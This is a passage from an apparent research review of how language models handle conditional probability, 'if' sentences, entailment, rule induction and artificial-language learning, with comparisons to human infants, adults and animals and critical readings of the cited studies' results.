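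Pulling uncertain estimates towards an average often helps, as in the partial pooling that GPT-2 approximated, but it can make the estimate for a whole differ from the sum of the estimates for its parts. Suppose that a typical block group has 1,300 people and a typical tract has 4,000. A tract with six typical block groups has 7,800 people. A model could estimate every block group correctly, then pull its estimate for this unusual tract down to 6,000. Each estimate would look reasonable on its own, but the tract estimate would be 1,800 lower than the sum of its block groups.

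### What makes an "if" sentence acceptable?

"If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd, even if the TV nearly always works. The probability of a working TV given socks is high, but it is just as high without socks, so the difference between the two (ΔP) is 0. "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off" has both a high conditional probability and a high ΔP. People generally find a conditional more acceptable when the first part supports the second.

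*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested four models on 144 conditionals that psychologists had already tested on people. The models estimated the probability of the second part given the first, then rated the whole sentence from 0 to 100. The table, calculated from the paper's statistical estimates, shows how many points a sentence's rating would gain if that probability rose from 0 to 1.

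| Model | First part irrelevant | First part supports second | Average rating of supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 35 | 63 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 65 | 71 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38 | 60 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 21 | 56 | 66 |

People gave supported sentences an average rating of 69. The larger Llama model came closest to using conditional probability alone, since its ratings rose with probability almost as steeply when the first part was irrelevant (socks) as when it was relevant (plugs). In the other three models, as in people, probability affected ratings much more when the first part was relevant. Three worked examples in the prompt made the larger Llama model sensitive to relevance too, so it could use relevance but didn't by default.

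All four models date from 2024, and the larger ones didn't reliably match people more closely. The probabilities the models stated correlated only weakly with the probabilities they assigned to the words themselves. A model's stated estimate of how likely an event is therefore differs from the probability it uses to predict the next word.

### What people infer from "if"

People often infer more from a conditional than it logically implies. If someone promises Paul €50 for mowing the lawn and he doesn't mow it, most people conclude that he didn't get the money. Logically he might have, since the promise doesn't cover that case. By contrast, people take "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

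In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested both inferences on 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People drew the first inference more than 88% of the time and the second 57% of the time. The models did about as well as people when the "if" part was true. When it was false, and the answer depended on what the speaker presumably meant, the models matched the expected answers much less often.

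Most of the models followed one of two fixed policies. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and several others applied strict logic, under which a false "if" part implies nothing about the "then" part. Llama 3.3 and others read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of the questions like Paul's and 17% of those like John's. Results did not differ reliably by language or by whether a model had been built for reasoning.

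Morosi and colleagues describe the models as accurate with literal meaning but weak at working out what a speaker intends. But a model that said the promise left Paul's payment open got no credit, although that is the logically correct answer. Such a model has understood the conditional and declined to guess. The human figure of 57% also shows that the pizza inference is far from automatic. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were not told whether to answer by strict logic or as an everyday listener would. Adding that instruction would show whether the strict models can make the everyday inference when asked to.

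### Can sentence probabilities reveal entailment?

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether entailment can be detected from a language model's probabilities, without asking the model about it.

Their starting point was a theory about speakers. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" gains nothing by adding "I have a cat", so speakers who avoid redundancy should rarely do so. A model that predicts their text perfectly would then have to give entailed sentences a low probability. The theory compares how probable sentence *y* is after *x* with how probable it is after itself, roughly

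$$\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid y)$$

If *x* entails *y*, then saying *y* after *x* adds as little as repeating *y*, so the score should be near 0. Otherwise, it should be higher.

Across several collections of sentence pairs, this score separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but entailed sentences got higher scores, the opposite of what was expected. The separation was generally better in models that predicted text better, and in one model it improved sharply after about a billion tokens of training. For sentences that depended on "and" or "or", the scores went in the expected direction.

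The theory seems to be wrong in assuming that people always avoid redundancy. Real writers repeat themselves, partly to explain. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles and found that 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence perhaps once in 100,000.

Word repetition could also explain the result. An entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it, and transformers tend to repeat words from their input, so a model would favour entailed sentences even without representing entailment. Merrill and colleagues compared the score with a baseline based on sentence length, which doesn't rule this out. A better test would use pairs that share the same words but differ in entailment. For example, "the dog chased the cat" entails "the cat was chased by the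 dog" but not "the dog was chased by the cat". Their smaller datasets on particular constructions, including passives, partly provide this test.

### Working out a rule from examples

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reversed the usual logic task by having models find the rule. The models read about small sets of objects, such as a "medium blue rectangle", and decided which ones fit the made-up word "wudsy". After each set they saw the correct labels. The rule might be that wudsy objects were blue or small but not both, or that they had the same shape as a yellow object in their set. Earlier experiments had tested people on the same 112 rules, using pictures.

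The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of about 75 objects, when participants had seen most of the evidence.

| | Rules about the object alone | Rules comparing it with others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 (fewer examples) | 70.3% | 70.9% |

The best models did at least as well as people on the simpler rules. The results on the comparison rules are less impressive, because GPT-4 scored only about 3 points higher than GPT-2, which failed the simpler rules. Many labels for the comparison rules must therefore be easy to guess without understanding the comparison.

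Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time. But by the end, its rule fit all the labels it had seen in only 44% of the simpler cases, compared with 82% for a program that searches through combinations of logical operators. For the comparison rules, GPT-4 never found a rule that fit all the labels, while the program found one in 23% of cases. GPT-4 tended to string together features of the wudsy objects it had seen.

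GPT-4 could not state any of the exclusive-or rules. For "circle or blue, but not both", it proposed a list of particular large green and medium yellow circles, which fitted 71% of the known labels. But in the first experiment, it labelled objects with an average accuracy of 98.7% over 34 simpler rules. Only three of those were exclusive-or rules, so its accuracy on those three must have averaged at least about 85%. GPT-4 could apparently sort the objects better than it could explain how, which is also common in people. It is more than three years old, so its failures may not apply to current models.

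### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is that no method can compute the permanent, a number calculated from the entries of a matrix, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and the steps before it.

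A system that only repeated familiar word pairings could not have produced these proofs, because nobody had written one to copy and the checker rejects lines that merely resemble mathematics. A shortcut like BERT's would not have helped either, since counting the rules in a problem can suggest that a statement is provable but doesn't supply the steps. Whatever mixture of search, memory and inference the systems used, they built long chains in which each step depends on particular earlier ones.

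The checker also lets a system succeed at mathematics despite bad judgment, because the system can try thousands of wrong ideas and keep the one that passes. A finished proof is therefore little evidence of how often the system's first guess was right. Nothing similar checks a model's estimate that a plant will close or that a medicine works. To make such an estimate, the model also has to weigh evidence of uncertain quality. A model could therefore help to prove VP ≠ VNP and still give a probability for the plant's closure that contradicts its own answers about the newspaper.

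## Do models learn more like humans, like other animals, or like neither?

People's probability estimates contradict each other too, but this shared mistake doesn't show that models and people learned in the same way. A better comparison is to give both the same new material to learn. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini on three artificial languages that psychologists had already taught to people. Both models read the material in a prompt, so their weights did not change.

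### Three artificial languages

The first language had nine nouns and came in two versions. Five of the nouns formed their plural with the regular ending "-ka" in one version, and three did in the other. Each of the remaining nouns had its own ending. The regular nouns were the most common, so most plurals ended in "-ka" in both versions. Learners then had to form the plurals of six new nouns.

| Use of "-ka" | Five of nine nouns regular | Three of nine nouns regular |
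|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the learning material | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

On average, adults and o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as it had appeared, which is the conditional probability of "-ka" given a plural. Ma and Xu therefore call o3-mini human-like but not GPT-4o, though by "human" they mean adults. Like children, GPT-4o used "-ka" much less when most nouns were irregular, but its use never came close to the children's 91.7%.

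The averages also don't show how individuals behaved, since a group can match a probability even if few of its members do. Some adults always used "-ka" and others rarely or never did, and the runs of o3-mini varied in the same way.

The second language had two kinds of marker word, each followed by its own set of content words, as in "alt deech erd hift". After reading 24 sentences, people judged 96 more. They quickly learned the order of markers and content words but took longer to learn which marker went with which words. They improved with practice, especially when there were only two markers, which made each one very common.

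Neither o3-mini nor GPT-4o improved, and making the markers more common didn't help. o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones, so it made slightly fewer errors than people did.

GPT-4o could have reached that score without learning the two categories. The 24 training sentences contained 48 marker-content pairs, and the language allowed only 12 different ones, so each occurred about four times. A learner that remembered these pairs could reject every sentence with a wrong pairing. When Ma and Xu asked GPT-4o to explain the language, it described the word order but never worked out which marker went with which words.

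The third task used strings of letters from an easy grammar and a harder one. Learners judged each string and were then told whether they were right. Both models improved with practice and did better on the easy grammar, as people had. Almost any learner would show both effects, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the models learn the way people do. The models also saw 120 strings, while people saw 480.

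### Finding words in speech

Adults and chatbots already know a language when they start learning an artificial one, whereas infants don't. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on transcripts of speech around children in 31 languages. The transcripts were written as phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, with no marks between words. If a model has learned which sounds belong together, the next sound should be hardest to predict at the start of a word.

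The trained models found word boundaries better than untrained ones in all 31 languages. About 180,000 words of training text were enough, and more text or a larger model added little, so models don't need trillions of tokens to learn this kind of regularity. Many children hear 180,000 words of speech within weeks.

However, the training text marked where utterances ended, and the best guide to a word boundary was usually the probability the model gave to the utterance ending there. The infants who heard continuous syllables had no such clue. Infants also have to work out the phonemes from sound, while the models received them as input. Goriely and Buttery do not claim to have simulated how children learn.

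Scores for different languages are hard to compare. Untrained models scored 20 out of 100 on Quechua and 55 on Cantonese, because boundaries placed at random are more often right when words are short. Cantonese words in these transcripts average 2.4 phonemes, compared with 6.2 for Quechua.

Models can also learn grammar from sounds. *From Babble to Words* (2024) trained models on 100 million words written as phonemes instead of in ordinary spelling. The models still learned grammar, though they did somewhat worse on some tasks.

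### The infant test on a network

French, Addyman and Mareschal (2011), in *TRACX*, ran the 1998 frequency-balanced infant experiment on a simple recurrent network, a very small language model that learned to predict the next syllable. Like the infants, it distinguished the rare words from part-words it had encountered equally often. *Statistical Learning in Speech* (2021) reports that a network modelled on the brain also made predictions in line with transitional probabilities in this kind of syllable stream.

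No one appears to have published this experiment on a transformer, though such a study may exist. A transformer would probably pass, since small ones trained on Markov chains came close to the correct conditional probabilities. *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?* (2022) shows how to adapt an infant experiment for a language model. It takes the ABA and ABB patterns from the 1999 study of seven-month-olds, builds strings from single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and measures the probability the model assigns to new strings after processing examples.

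French and colleagues also tested their own network, TRACX, which takes in two syllables and tries to reproduce them rather than predict anything. If it succeeds, it treats the pair as one unit and combines that unit with the next syllable. The table gives the difference between the results for words and part-words, divided by their sum. A positive number means the learner learned the words better. The sizes aren't comparable across columns, because they come from looking times, choices or network errors.

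| Experiment | What distinguishes words from part-words | People | Predicting network | TRACX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, 1996 | Frequency and forward probability | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Infants, 1998 | Forward probability | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Adults, 2008 | Forward probability | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Adults, 2008 | Backward probability | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.32 |

The two networks learn in different ways, but both passed the 1998 test, and only the experiment in the last row separates them. In that experiment, a syllable predicted the next one with a probability of 0.20 inside a word and 0.33 across a word boundary. But it predicted the one before it with a probability of 1.0 inside a word and 0.20 across a boundary. Adults still chose the words, while the predicting network favoured the part-words.

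A perfect predictor of the next syllable would also give the part-words the higher probability, because 0.33 is more than 0.20, so the predicting network did not fail to learn. A left-to-right transformer's next-token probabilities should favor the part-words too, for much the same reason that such models have trouble reversing facts.

French and colleagues conclude that people recognise chunks instead of predicting what comes next. The results show that forward prediction isn't enough, but links between pairs could also explain them. The two-way association rule that fits the infants' results gives a strength of 0.20 for the words and 0.14 for the part-words, so a learner with such links would also choose the words.

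A learner's score therefore matters less than which explanations the test rules out. Counting pairs could explain even a perfect score on the 1996 test, but a small, reliable preference on the 1998 test is much harder to explain that way. Identifying the algorithm behind that preference requires further tests on which the remaining candidates would produce different results.

### In what order do they learn?

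Mirman, Graf Estes and Magnuson (2010), in *Computational Modeling of Statistical Learning*, compared the effects of frequency and conditional probability on a network that predicted the next syllable. Part-words, which span a word boundary, occurred 17.5% more often than the rare words, but their transitional probability at that boundary was about 0.59, compared with 1.0 inside the words. The network predicted the part-words better early in training, but predicted the rare words better after about 150 passes through the stream.

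Mirman and colleagues suggest that the rats that ignored transitional probability might have learned it with more exposure. The comparison between the network and the rats is doubtful because every syllable in the part-words was twice as frequent as the syllables in the rare words. The network's early preference may have come from the frequency of single syllables, which the rats did not seem to track. More exposure might still help rats, but the network's results are weak evidence that it would.

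Transformers trained on ordinary text also make this shift from frequency to conditional probability. Honeybees moved only from learning single items to learning pairs, while people learned large chunks before the pairs inside them. On this evidence, models start out like bees, tracking frequency, but later learn conditional probabilities, which the bees showed no sign of learning.

But the resemblance is loose. The bees and people saw several shapes at once, while a language model reads tokens in sequence. Researchers inferred what the bees had learned from their choices, and what the models had learned from how closely their predictions matched counts in the training text. A bee or an infant also starts with an evolved brain and some experience of seeing, but a model starts with random weights.

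Whether people learn parts or wholes first may also depend on the task. French and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which adults listened to a stream of syllables and became worse at recognising part of a word as they learned the whole. TRACX reproduced this result by learning the parts first and then gradually forgetting them, but the predicting network did not reproduce it. Adults may therefore start with small pieces when they learn words from speech, even though they start with large chunks in scenes.

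### Data and conversation

Llama 3's training text was more than 100,000 times the size of the 100 million words that researchers often use to approximate a child's experience. Success at that scale shows what a learner can extract from text, but not what it could extract from the amount of language a child encounters. Smaller models trained on 100 million words are better evidence, and some learned rare constructions even after researchers had removed every direct example.

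In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) regard language models as idealised statistical learners. They think people might also learn grammar statistically, since these models produce grammatical sentences without built-in rules of language. But they also argue that people learn through conversation. For example, when an adult asks a child to clarify a sentence, the child learns that it was unclear.

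To show that feedback matters, researchers compared an early GPT-3 model with a later one that had also learned from human ratings of its answers. Both had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The dog with the cats". Across nine kinds of sentence, the original model's accuracy did not correlate with people's (−0.04), while the later model's correlated strongly (0.86). The later model was worse at grammar, correctly choosing "is" after phrases like "The dog with the cats" 28% of the time, compared with 97% for the original.

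This is weak evidence about feedback. OpenAI built the later model on a different base model, which had also been trained on computer code, so the ratings may not explain the change. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that each learner's best result was 1 and its worst 0. The correlation therefore shows that people and the later model tended to do worse on the same sentences, but not that they made similar numbers of errors. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues also acknowledge that feedback is unlikely to be why people make these mistakes.

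They also cite better evidence, from three artificial-language experiments by Frinsel and colleagues (2024) in which adults needed feedback to learn an alternation like the one between "gave the book to John" and "gave John the book". But feedback isn't necessary for all conditional structure, because infants learned from minutes of listening, and language models learn verb agreement before anyone rates their answers. Feedback may matter most when a learner has few examples. Researchers could test this by adding feedback to the training of a model that has read only about as many words as a child encounters.

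### Built-in biases

Toro has a different explanation for why models need so much data. He argues that standard language models have to search for patterns without the biases that direct infants and animals to useful information. When infants learn words, for example, they give more weight to consonants, which distinguish words better than vowels do. Rats and dogs attend more to vowels, which are easier to hear but less informative. Newly hatched chicks prefer things that move like animals, which helps them quickly learn which animal to follow.

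Toro suggests building in biases suited to a task, which should reduce the number of examples a model needs. But models already have some biases, including one towards relations between nearby words. Useful biases can also be learned. In one of Toro's examples, infants come to concentrate on the sounds of their native language, which they can do only after hearing it. A model could acquire similar preferences early in training.

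An evolved brain doesn't guarantee fast learning either. The macaques that learned to touch positions in reverse order needed far more practice than children did. Toro notes that starlings, Bengalese finches, keas and crows have also learned sequences with nested dependencies, given suitable training and materials. How quickly an animal learns therefore depends on how well its biases fit the task. Researchers could test whether the same is true of language models by adding one bias at a time and measuring how much less data the model needs.

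### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik describe language models as cultural technologies, tools that help people pass on what others already know. In their view, models are powerful imitators, but children can also find out things that nobody has told them. Yiu and colleagues tested whether models could discover new tools and unfamiliar causal structures, as children can.

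The distinction fits training on text well, because the model's loss depends on matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true. It fits less well when a model learns from the results of its own actions. In the padlock game, for example, retraining a small transformer on its own attempts largely stopped it from overestimating its chance of success. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP also go beyond transmission.

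However, a program checked the proofs, and the padlock either opened or stayed shut, so in both cases something other than imitation showed whether an attempt had worked. These examples are compatible with the view that imitating text is not enough, but they count against treating that as a permanent limit on language models. They don't show that models explore as children do, since a child playing with a new toy often decides what to try without being given a goal.

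### Controls from animal research

Psychologists who study animals have long had to guard against reading too much or too little into behaviour. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, recommend using the same controls to study AI. Their best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unintended cues from his owner.

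Researchers made the opposite mistake with dogs. In early experiments, a researcher hid a treat in a container, moved the container out of sight and left the treat somewhere else. Dogs often failed to find it, so researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects. Tokenisation can similarly hide what a language model can do. Models added large numbers much more accurately when the tokens grouped the digits starting from the right.

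These controls don't cover every problem with testing a language model. Its training text may include the paper describing the experiment, a problem that doesn't arise with dogs. But researchers can also remove examples from a model's training text or disable its attention heads, which gives them more direct evidence about how it learned than behaviour alone.

Both kinds of caution apply to Ma and Xu's second artificial language. GPT-4o may have learned less than its score suggests, and o3-mini may have learned more. In some runs, o3-mini explained that it had taken "correct" to mean identical to one of the examples, a reasonable reading of the instructions. When Ma and Xu asked it to repair ungrammatical sentences, it succeeded almost every time by referring back to the examples. Asking which of two new sentences fits the language better would avoid the confusion over "correct", and using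 test sentences with only new marker-content pairs would rule out memory for pairs.
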